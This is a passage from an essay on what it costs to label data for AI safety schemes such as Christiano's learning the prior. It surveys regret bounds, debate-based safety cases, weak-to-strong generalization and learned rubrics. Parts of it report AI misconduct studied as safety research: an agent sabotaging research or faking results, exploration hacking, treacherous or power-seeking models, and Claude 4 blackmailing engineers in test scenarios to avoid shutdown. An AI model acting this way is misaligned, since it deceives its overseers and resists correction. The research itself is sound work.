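more mistakes than the best rule. The first term is the price of dropping bad rules slowly, and the second is the price of overreacting to single inputs. The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then √(T ln M / 2). With 1,000 rules and a million inputs, that is 1,858 extra mistakes, or 0.19 percent.

Mathematicians have proved similar bounds for models with continuous parameters, but only if the loss is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so small downhill steps lead towards the bottom from any starting point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training may end in a poor one. Christiano argued that this would hinder good and bad models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. Any workable safety scheme also needs an explanation of why a model that does what people want is not much harder to find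 than one that doesn't. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly supported his view, and was prepared to revise it if others did not.

### The price of labelling one input in a hundred

The bound assumes that the learner sees the right answer to every input. If people label only a random share q, the learner can count each labelled mistake 1/q times, so that every input still counts once on average. But the updates are now rare and large, and the price of overreacting grows with the square of their size. Each labelled input contributes 1/q² times as much to that price, and only a share q of inputs contribute, so the second term grows by a factor of 1/q:

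ln M / η + ηT / (8q).

With the best η, the sum is √(T ln M / (2q)), which is 1/√q times the bound with full labelling. Labelling 1 percent of inputs therefore makes the bound ten times larger.

For 1,000 rules, a million inputs and labels at 8.33 dollars each, the figures are as follows.

| Share labelled | Labels | Wages per input | Size of bound | Extra mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
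| 100% | 1,000,000 | $8.33 | 1 | 0.19% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 83 cents | 3.2 | 0.59% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.3 cents | 10 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8 cents | 32 | 5.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.008 cents | 316 | 59% |

The last column depends only on the number of labels. If n is that number and ε is the acceptable share of extra mistakes, then n = ln M / (2ε²). This is almost the same formula that Hoeffding's inequality gave for a fixed pool, without the term for confidence. On average, a changing stream therefore need not require more labels than a fixed pool, provided that one of the rules stays good throughout. As before, the formula greatly overestimates the number of labels that real networks need.

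The cost also depends on the organisers' aim. If they accept 1.9 percent extra mistakes, 10,000 labels are enough for a million inputs or a billion, so the cost per input approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. But Christiano's goal is for the average loss to keep falling in proportion to 1/√T, which requires people to keep labelling a constant share of inputs. If that share is 1 percent, the organisers pay 8.3 cents per input indefinitely.

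### Published results on buying fewer labels

No method can avoid this in the worst case. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studied learners that see only some of the labels. A 2005 result from the same researchers, quoted by Castro and colleagues, shows that with m labels the regret can be as high as a constant times T√(ln(M − 1)/m). This matches the calculation above apart from the constant, so keeping regret down to √T requires a number of labels proportional to T.

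Easier cases need fewer labels. Castro and colleagues designed a learner that requests labels more often when the rules disagree. It requests a label with a probability of about 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of rules that predict yes, weighted by the learner's trust in each rule. This probability is 100 percent when the rules split evenly, 36 percent when they split 90 to 10, and about 4 percent when they split 99 to 1. The learner keeps the same worst-case guarantee as one that sees every label. If one rule beats all the others by an average margin of Δ on every input, the learner needs about √T/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithms. With a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 100,000 labels for a million inputs (10 percent) and 1 million labels for 100 million inputs (1 percent).

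Steadier problems also have lower regret bounds. In *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019), the bound scales with the square root of how much the best rule's losses vary over time, so a hundredth of the variation gives a tenth of the bound.

Choosing inputs carefully can reduce the number of labels needed only up to a point. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) shows that if even the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, some problems still need about η times as many labels as random labelling would. For example, if no network can match the labellers on more than 90 percent of inputs, η is at least 0.1, and careful selection can save at most about 90 percent of the labels on those problems.

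A label can be more useful if it arrives before the decision. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query reveals the best available answer before the learner decides. For 1,000 rules, a million inputs and 100,000 queries, the learner makes at most about 1,400 more mistakes than the best rule, compared with 5,900 if the same number of labels arrive afterwards. This is because the human answers beat the best rule on many inputs if it often errs, and the rule is easy to identify if it seldom errs. With only 10,000 queries, the guarantee is no better than the one for labelling inputs at random. The organisers would also have to make some users wait for a person to answer.

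### When the right answers change as well

All these calculations compare the learner with a single rule that never changes. But the right answer for the same input can change, for example because a disease has evolved. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) covers the case where the right answer changes on a share Δ of possible inputs from one step to the next. If the learner trains on its last m labels, the older ones are partly out of date, which adds an error of roughly mΔ. Having only m labels adds an error of roughly d/m, where d measures how complicated the possible rules are. The total error is smallest when m is about √(d/Δ), which makes it about √(dΔ), or √(dΔ ln(1/Δ)) in the full result.

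That error never goes away. If d is 10 and one answer in a million changes at each step, the error is about 1.2 percent, up to a constant factor. If people label only a share q of the inputs, the answers change by Δ/q between labels. The error therefore grows by a factor of 1/√q, as before, and reaches about 12 percent when people label 1 percent of inputs. Here, labelling a constant share of inputs only keeps the error rate constant, and the labelling needed per input does not fall over time.

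In learning the prior, z* can go out of date too. If dog breeders introduce a new breed, people who follow the old instruction book will mislabel it, and retraining teaches the network to repeat their mistake. The organisers would then have to search for a new z*. Repeating the whole setup from the dog example every year would add 43 cents per input to the cost of the test labels, at a million inputs a year.

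Christiano's argument assumes a correct training signal. One reader of his post noted that the network can adapt to new inputs in small steps, but all the generalization it avoids then has to come from the training signal. In learning the prior, people with z* do that generalizing. Their labels matter even when no single decision does, because Christiano also described a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people could not understand those steps, AI systems could still do great harm through a series of decisions that each look harmless.

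### Asking only when plausible models disagree

Random labelling mostly covers inputs that the network already handles well, and it will probably miss a very rare failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a learner that decides when to ask the person it imitates for help. It keeps a large collection of models of that person and updates their probabilities using Bayes' theorem. It considers every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α makes the learner more cautious.

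The learner gives each possible answer with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a 90 percent probability that the person would answer "husky" and 10 percent that they would answer "malamute", and another model gives 60 and 40 percent. The learner answers "husky" 60 percent of the time and "malamute" 10 percent, and asks the person in the remaining 30 percent.

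This means that while the true model of the person is in the serious set, a treacherous model in the collection cannot make the learner do anything to which the true model gives zero probability. The true model stays in the serious set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial probability. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, as long as it stays there, events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the learner in charge, though the guarantee weakens over longer periods.

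Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and |A| the number of possible answers. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, questions become rarer, although they may never stop. By a standard inequality, the expected number of questions grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of inputs. This bound quadruples when T grows eightfold.

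The constant in the bound is enormous. In a toy example about restaurant recommendations, the learner had 531,441 models, 17 possible answers and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start out equally probable, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Yet the learner asked only 487 questions on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit over bad recommendations. About five eighths of those steps involved no request, so the learner asked a question for roughly 4 percent of the requests. At $8.33 per question, that is 33 cents per request, but the rate of questions was still falling.

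This would be much more expensive to compute with real networks, because each model in the collection would be a whole network. At 0.04 cents per answer, the mid-2026 price for exam questions, running ten networks on each input costs 0.4 cents. Running 100 costs 4 cents, about as much per input as the 5,000 test labels in the first example. Training the networks costs extra, and the collection in the theory is far larger than 100.

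A small collection may also agree for the wrong reason. Ten networks trained on D would probably all learn the snow rule, so they would agree about a husky on grass and no label would be requested. In an online discussion of the paper, one researcher argued that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and more so as they get larger. Another thought that training from different random starting points might still produce several of the most probable models. Cohen and colleagues name two other weaknesses. The collection has to contain an exact model of the person, which is often unrealistic, and α has to be well below w, whose value is unknown.

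Someone also has to answer each question before the learner can act. At 50 dollars an hour, keeping one person on duty around the clock costs 438,000 dollars a year, or 44 cents per input at a million inputs a year, even if few questions arrive. Random labelling avoids this expense because its labels can wait until office hours.

### Training throughout deployment in a 2025 safety case sketch

Another way to avoid the penalty for labelling few inputs is to let AI systems judge all of them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

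The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. During each run, every action the agent takes is debated, a simulated human judge decides who wins, and the agent retrains every k steps. At an invented price of 10 cents per debate, judging 10,000 actions costs $1,000. Human judges would cost $83,333, at about $8.33 per judgement. A separately trained version of the model then debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if every debate ends with the verdict that it is true.

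The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the agent to debate well. Second, a good debater in this game gives wrong answers at most a fraction ε′ of the time. Third, retraining keeps the error rate during deployment below a slightly higher limit, ε. Fourth, sabotage requires more bad actions than this limit allows in one run. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1 percent, it can be expected to take up to 10 bad ones, so sabotage must require clearly more than 10. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as possible, because they cannot tell where the judge fails.

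Imperfect judging adds a second term to Christiano's bound:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The new term is proportional to T, so it adds a fixed average loss of ρε′ per decision, which more training of the same kind does not remove. If ρ is $10, k is 100 and ε′ is 1 percent, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, where each adds 10 cents per decision. Beyond that point, the judge's errors cost more than the delay.

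People still have work to do, because the simulated judge has to match human judgement, which has to be good enough in the first place. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts. Another gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and the sketch says its argument "is not strong with current techniques".

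*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases generally for paying too little attention to harms over a system's whole life, although addressing such harms is a central purpose of safety cases in other industries. The sketch does cover training after release, but it does not define what counts as one action in the data centre. Both the cost of judging and the limit on bad actions depend on that definition.

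### Errors that no later label can correct

Retraining helps only if the system and its users survive the mistake. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is at least as large as the total at stake, and Christiano's bound provides no guarantee. He accepted this and treated catastrophes as a separate problem. Buhl and colleagues also say that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, because a few errors are enough to cause disaster and retraining comes too late. They suggest running debates on proposed actions before the agent chooses one, which they expect to help but not fully solve the problem.

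*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows why ordinary regret bounds are too weak when mistakes can be catastrophic. These bounds let total regret grow as long as the average per decision goes to zero. If each unit of regret is a disaster, a regret of √T over T decisions allows 1,000 disasters in a million decisions. The paper instead requires the total added chance of catastrophe to go to zero, and lets the learner ask a mentor before acting.

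In general, a learner whose rate of questions to the mentor falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. But Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the added risk and the rate of questions go to zero as T grows, provided the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods.

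Their algorithm also assumes that if x and x′ are close, doing for x what the mentor would do for x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do for x. The learner can therefore act alone on inputs that resemble ones the mentor has already handled, and ask about the rest. In learning the prior, the mentor would be a person with z*, and the people on duty would have to answer before the system acts. The guarantee is relative to that person, so if z* leads the person into a catastrophic mistake, asking for help does not prevent it.

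## Language models as labellers following a learned text

In every variant so far, people read z* and apply it to new inputs. A language model can do the same work. At 0.04 cents per answer, the mid-2026 price for exam questions, it could label all one million inputs for 400 dollars. The organisers would then not need test labels from people or a network to imitate those people.

In many experiments, a model learns a text from data, and that model or another then applies the text to new inputs. Hardly any of these experiments were designed to test learning the prior, and each leaves out some part of it. Most include a search for a text that fits D, but they usually lack a person who judges whether the text is plausible, and many test the text only on more inputs from the same pool as D. The text need not be a list of rules. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) describes statistical models,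 including models of change over time, whose parameters are phrases in ordinary language.

### Principles learned from 65 preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) compresses people's choices between chatbot replies into a few written principles. D consists of pairs of replies, and the label records which reply people preferred. For each pair, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite reply. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the principles that reproduce the most human choices form the final text, or constitution. A model given this constitution labels pairs that were not used in the search.

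The main test used 65 pairs for the search and 65 others for the labelling, and the results were averaged over six runs. With the original labels, the constitution did not help, because the default choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, already reflected most of people's preferences. The model matched 73 percent of people's choices without the constitution and 68 percent with it. The researchers then reversed every label, so that D contradicted the model's default choices. GPT-4o now matched 27 percent of the new labels without a constitution and 66 percent with one. With 324 pairs for each purpose, the figures were 34 and 61 percent.

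One run cost about $2.20 at 2024 prices, including the labelling, whereas setup in the dog example cost $433,333 in wages. But the run used a tiny D of 65 pairs. If D held a million examples and the search scored 20 candidate texts on all of them at 0.04 cents per answer, the scoring would cost $8,000, or 0.8 cents per deployment input.

The search resembles the part of Christiano's formula that rewards a text for fitting D. Its only possible counterpart to the human prior is a rule that drops principles relevant to less than a tenth of the data. In three of the six runs on the original labels, the constitution included a principle that favoured wordy or redundant replies. Like the snow rule for huskies, such a principle fits the data, but a person asked to judge its plausibility would probably remove it. That judgement would be cheap for texts this short, since 4,000 comparisons at one minute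 each would cost $3,333, or 0.3 cents per input. The experiment took its new pairs from the same pool as the old ones, so it did not test generalization from D to D*.

### Instructions that fit the old problems too closely

For shifted inputs, the best evidence comes from prompt optimization, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score on training examples. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) optimized instructions on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones. In one kind of puzzle, the solver has to work out where an object ends up after a series of swaps. The training puzzles had three objects, and the test puzzles had five or seven.

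A small model attempted 36 training puzzles in 12 batches, and GPT-4o rewrote the instructions after each batch in response to the mistakes. With an existing method called TextGrad, the instructions grew from 41 tokens to 351. With the longer instructions, average accuracy rose from 88 to 91 percent on new puzzles of the familiar three-object kind, but fell from 42.0 to 39.8 percent on unfamiliar seven-object puzzles. The two sets of figures come from different small models, so only the directions of change are comparable.

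Fu and colleagues blame rules that are too narrow. For counting objects, a broad rule is to list every item before giving the total. A narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables, which corrects one training example and is useless almost everywhere else. Their remedy is to look for the text that minimises

error on D + λ × length × (1 − average scope),

where scope measures how widely a rule applies, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Christiano's formula has the same structure, with a term for fit and a term that holds the fit in check. But a short, general text can still be false, and nobody asked people whether they believed the instructions. In practice the method doesn't even calculate the penalty. A model judges whether a rewrite has made the rules narrower and, if so, asks for a more general version.

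The final instructions were 160 tokens long, and accuracy on the seven-object puzzles was 47 percent. The method lost about two points on three-object puzzles. A run cost 98 cents, compared with 63 cents for TextGrad, because it made about twice as many calls to GPT-4o. Some of the benefit came from these extra calls. Averaged over four small models, the method beat TextGrad on the harder puzzles by 5 to 9 points, but by only 0.5 to 5.4 points when TextGrad made as many calls.

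Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, also reports that automatically chosen prompts often do worse on shifted inputs, because the search optimises them for a single pool of inputs. Going from three objects to seven is a mild shift, since the same reasoning still works. A labeller using a text learned from examples on snow to label examples on grass could easily lose more than two points.

### Hypotheses checked against published research

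Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, came closer to the full scheme. Their tasks included detecting deception, AI-written text and mental stress. A model reads a few labelled examples and writes hypotheses about what distinguishes the two classes. Another step applies each hypothesis to more examples and gives it the score

accuracy + α√(log t / m),

where t counts the steps so far, m is the number of examples on which the program has tried the hypothesis, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials, which might be better than their record suggests. When several of the best hypotheses fail on an example, it goes into a pool, and once the pool is full the model writes new hypotheses to explain those failures.

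The method uses published research in one of two ways. Either the model revises its hypotheses using summaries of relevant papers, or half of the final list comes directly from the papers. The researchers reserved half the list because scoring on the data alone sometimes replaced hypotheses from the literature with ones that fit a particular data set but might not hold elsewhere. The literature therefore partly fills the role of the human prior. The researchers also surveyed people about how plausible the hypotheses were, but did not use the answers to guide the search.

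On data sets that differed from the training data, models were 3.4 percent more accurate with hypotheses from both the literature and the data than with hypotheses from the data alone. They were 9.0 percent more accurate than when given a few labelled examples, and 15.8 percent more accurate than with hypotheses from the literature alone. So prior knowledge from the literature helped on these data sets, though much less than the data did.

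The hypotheses also helped people. According to the project's web page, *hypogenic demo*, people's accuracy at spotting AI-written text was 59 percent without the hypotheses and 73 percent with them, and their accuracy at spotting deception improved by 7 percentage points. This is direct evidence that a text learned by machine can help people label new inputs, which is all z* has to do in the original scheme. Participants earned an average of 12 dollars an hour. At that wage, a ten-minute label costs 2 dollars, and 5,000 labels cost one cent per deployment input.

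### One text, two readers

If a language model reads z* in place of a person, the result depends on how a trained network generalizes from D to D*. This makes the proposal circular, because z* was meant to avoid relying on that generalization. jon_crescent had the same worry about AI assistants, but here it applies to the labeller itself.

In the experiment with reversed preferences, the results depended heavily on which model used the constitutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, matched 39 percent of the reversed labels with constitutions that GPT-4o had written, barely more than the 36 percent it matched without them. GPT-4o matched 66 percent with the same constitutions, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 27 percent of the pairs. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did better with such a constitution than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not as well as GPT-4o.

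A high score doesn't prove that a model is following the text, either. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few unusual principles can make a model adopt an "opposite persona", which reverses its normal preferences even on pairs that no principle covers. This would produce good scores in their experiment, where every original label was reversed, but bad scores wherever D matches the model's normal preferences on some points and contradicts them on others.

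A model's training can also determine what the text contains. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, had GPT-4o write hypotheses for five tasks, sometimes with 30 labelled examples and sometimes with only a description of the task. The best of five hypotheses averaged 68.6 percent accuracy either way. For detecting pneumonia in medical images, the hypotheses written without examples were slightly more accurate, at 75.9 percent against 74.7. Even examples with reversed labels had little effect on what the model wrote. A z* produced like this would contain the model's prior assumptions rather than what could be learned from D.

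Scoring the candidates on D seems to remedy this. The constitutions did pick up reversed labels, and when Findeis and colleagues removed the steps that tested and filtered principles, GPT-4o's agreement with those labels fell from 66 to 41 percent. But scoring can only correct the text on points that D tests. The snow rule scores perfectly on D, so a search run entirely by models would have to rely on a model's judgement of what is plausible to reject it.

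The circularity matters little for dog photographs. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they share many of the assumptions that make the wolf rule seem more sensible to people. Their judgements on D* are probably much closer to a person's than those of a network that has seen only D. The circularity is more serious for questions whose answers people cannot check, which are the ones that worried Christiano. If the organisers do not trust a network on such questions, labels from a similar network give them no independent reason to trust it.

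### When to buy fresh expert judgements

A model can also learn to label from a small number of expert judgements, with experts giving more when it becomes unreliable. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment. Training took far more grades than an expert could supply, so most came from a proxy, which was a second copy of the model being trained.

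Like a reward model that imitates debate judges, a proxy is reliable only for work similar to what it learned from. As training continues, the writing model learns to write stories that the proxy overrates, and the expert's grades stop rising and then fall. This is called over-optimization. To limit it, the researchers train the writing model against the proxy for 50 steps, then have the expert grade 100 new stories. They repeat this until the expert's grades drop significantly, then collect fresh judgements, update the proxy and start again.

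The proxy learned from the expert either by following a rubric, a written grading guide based on ten graded examples, or by training on thousands of the expert's written critiques. The critique-trained proxy was updated at fixed intervals instead of after a drop. Ye and Benton compared both methods with training on the expert's own grades throughout, and that training raised quality by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

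| Task | How the proxy learned | Reduction in expert judgements | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Rubric | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Stories | Training on critiques, small batches | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Stories | Training on critiques, large batches | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Plans | Rubric | 30 times fewer | about 35% |
| Plans | Training on critiques | 10 times fewer | 100% |

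The rubric runs for stories used about 3,000 expert judgements, which implies about 150,000 for the full gain. Reading a 1,000-word story takes four minutes, so ten minutes for a grade and a critique is a fair guess. At $8.33 each, 3,000 judgements cost $25,000 and 150,000 cost $1.25 million. Recovering 80 percent of the gain would take about 7,500 judgements, or $62,500, and recovering all of it about 50,000, or $417,000. If the trained model then served a million inputs, the cost per input would be 2.5 cents with 3,000 judgements, 6.3 cents with 7,500 and 42 cents with 50,000.

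These wages are hypothetical, because a stronger Claude model acted as the expert in both tasks and no human graded anything. Each method also had only one or two runs. Even so, the rubric runs suggest where an expert's time would go. Most judgements were used to check for over-optimization and choose between candidate rubrics, while writing each rubric took only ten judgements.

The expert's critiques were more useful than the scores. A proxy that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both, while one that learned only from the scores became over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. Choosing which stories the expert should critique made no difference to the rubrics.

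The rubric resembles z because it is a readable text that a model applies to new work. The loop also resembles step 3 of Barnes's procedure, in which people make fresh judgements as the search moves into new territory. But there is no D with known answers, and nobody judges whether the rubric is plausible. The test topics also came from the same pool as the training topics, so the shift came only from the changing stories and plans.

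Following a learned text also worked less well than training on the critiques. For plans, following a rubric was no better than using an untrained proxy with a standard grading prompt, which recovered 39 percent of the gain. Another method put the expert's advice into the writing model's instructions and recovered 25 percent for plans and nothing for stories. Only training on the critiques recovered most of the gain, but it stores what the proxy has learned in its weights, where people cannot read it. If this holds for other tasks, a short z* would leave out much of what an expert knows.

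### What a million model-made labels cost

The price of 0.04 cents was for exam questions, which are short. The length of a learned text matters more because the model rereads the whole text for every input, as *RubriX* (2026) points out for grading rubrics. At the invented price of $1 per million tokens, the 160-token instructions for the puzzles add 0.016 cents to each label. A z* of 42,000 tokens, or about 31,000 words, adds 4.2 cents, as much per input as the 5,000 human labels. The organisers could then have the model label only 5,000 inputs, for about $210, and train a faster network on those. A library of 100 million tokens would cost $100 per label and would not fit into most models' context windows, so the labeller would again need assistants to search it.

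When z* is short, the computation costs almost nothing, but no person has judged any input from D*, so human audits become a cost again. The table uses the ten-minute checks described earlier and assumes that the distilled network's answers also cost 0.04 cents each.

| Who labels a million inputs | Wages | Computation | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label 5,000 and a network imitates them | $41,667 | $400 | 4.2 cents |
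| A language model labels everything | none | $400 | 0.04 cents |
| The same, with 456 human checks | $3,800 | $400 | 0.4 cents |
| The same, with 4,600 human checks | $38,333 | $400 | 3.9 cents |

Without an audit, the language model costs about a hundredth as much as the original scheme. With the larger audit, of 4,600 checks, it saves only 8 percent. That comparison is a little unfair, because a network that imitates people needs checking too. The same audit would bring the network's cost to 8 cents, about twice the language model's. The smaller audit is precise enough only if the labeller is right about 95 percent of the time, and none of the models that labelled preferences came close to that.

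*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to trust labels just because several other models agree on them in an audit. It compared AI judges that followed rubrics from six methods, including the constitutions, and found that judges could agree and still be easy to fool. For instance, a rubric that asks for helpful and factual answers may lead a judge to reward a fluent reply with an invented 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

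Keeping only the criteria that matched people's preferences raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. Rewriting the criteria to block known tricks cut the share of deceptive answers that received high scores from 46 to 36 percent, while agreement between the judges hardly changed. An audit based on agreement would therefore have missed both the high scores for deceptive answers and the improvement.

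Models that check labels against the same z* also miss whatever it omits. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that an AI judge cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric. If the instruction book leaves out a breed, several models may agree on the nearest breed it does describe. A person who knows dogs could see that the label is wrong, but at $50 an hour that check costs another $8.33.

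## Relying on generalization with no test labels

A language model could label a million inputs for about 400 dollars, but developers can also spend nothing on labelling test inputs. They can train a network on inputs whose answers people can judge, deploy it on D*, and trust it to generalize. Their only expense on D* is then the computation for each answer, and this is the baseline for judging the expense of any labelling scheme.

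### What a safer method has to match

Christiano wanted learning the prior to perform about as well as a network trained directly on D, at a similar cost. The prior only had to be as good as a network can learn, not perfect. He argued that an inferior system is unstable because a more efficient one can easily displace it. His main example was an inner reasoner that works out a better prior than the network's own. The same reasoning applies to a company that could save money by dropping an expensive safety method.

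Shah thought developers might not have to meet this standard. Even with a human-like prior, a network might seek power and give human-like answers only to get it. Developers therefore need a remedy for misaligned goals anyway, and Shah thought this remedy might also remove the danger of a bad prior. If so, they could keep ordinary training, which may be much easier. But the remedy would not help with the huskies, because a network can learn the snow rule without having any goals.

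### Weak supervisors and strong students in 2023

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a capable model can learn the right lesson from a supervisor that makes many mistakes. The supervisor was a small model, standing in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves.

They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

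PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were weakest for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where the PGR was usually about 0.1.

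Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding an auxiliary loss, a term in the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. None of the methods they tried worked in every setting.

Students often improved early in training and then began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 0.15, but finding that point requires correct labels. A few trustworthy labels can therefore help even developers who mostly rely on generalization.

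In these experiments, the examples the supervisor labelled came from the same pool as the test examples. The team also ran a test closer to the step from D to D*, training models on correct labels for easy examples and testing them on hard ones. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300, often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

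### When imitation is easy

Burns and colleagues worried that their results were too optimistic, because their student models were poor at predicting the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. Future models will probably predict very well what people will say, since they learn from so much human writing. They could easily learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the answer supported by the evidence they have.

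To test an extreme case, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question and asked what the student thought. The student could then imitate its supervisor perfectly by copying that answer. Almost all of the generalization beyond the supervisor disappeared, with the average PGR falling from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the auxiliary loss.

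In learning the prior, by contrast, easy imitation is an advantage, because the network is supposed to reproduce the judgements of people who use z*. A network that predicts people better should need fewer test labels. If the result for easy imitation carries over to future models, better prediction of people will also make relying on generalization riskier. But imitation limits the network to the labellers' accuracy, while weak-to-strong generalization is meant to exceed the supervisor's.

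### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

People who label D* may find its inputs unfamiliar as well as difficult. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then used its labels for distorted photographs to train a stronger model. The stronger model did worse than the weak one on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

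Their remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one. It beat the best alternative by 33 to 57 percent, depending on the task, and usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any information about which one that was. RAVEN depends on some supervisors being more accurate than others under the shift. If every supervisor had learned the snow rule, changing their weights would not help.

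*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests methods that use labels only for easier tasks, or no labels. In one test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The prompt also mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Like the snow behind the huskies, the character's opinion was easy to notice and had nothing to do with the right answer.

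In some other tests, 99 or 100 percent of the training examples for detecting malicious computer commands were harmless. In others, some of the questions were political claims with no objective answer. No method reliably did well on any of these three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures because they had held back correct answers, which developers would not have for tasks beyond human ability.

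Results on generalizing from easy to hard examples also became less encouraging. Some work in 2024 found that training on easy examples was almost as good as training on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) rated difficulty by how well models did on each example and found only limited generalization from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

Some evidence also favours collecting fewer labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), training without human labels matched or exceeded human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant.

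In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. On a task of judging chatbot replies, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The same money would pay for 2,160 ten-minute labels, but a method that worked on every task would only have to be found once.

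The methods did not transfer very well. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods with Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The search also depended on labels, because the agents could submit answers an unlimited number of times to a server that scored them against the correct answers.

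Later work at Anthropic by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to look for training methods and data that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these failures significantly, and the improvement extended beyond the tests used in the search.

### A gap in Claude's training

Anthropic encountered the problem of unfamiliar inputs with its Claude 4 models. Most of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. This had been enough when people mainly chatted with the models. But when researchers had Claude 4 act on its own in fictional scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to the shortage of tool use in the safety training.

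The first experiment trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Training on about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts in which it also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and 85 million tokens of these reduced it to about 1 percent. But training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it could improve the test results without solving the problem.

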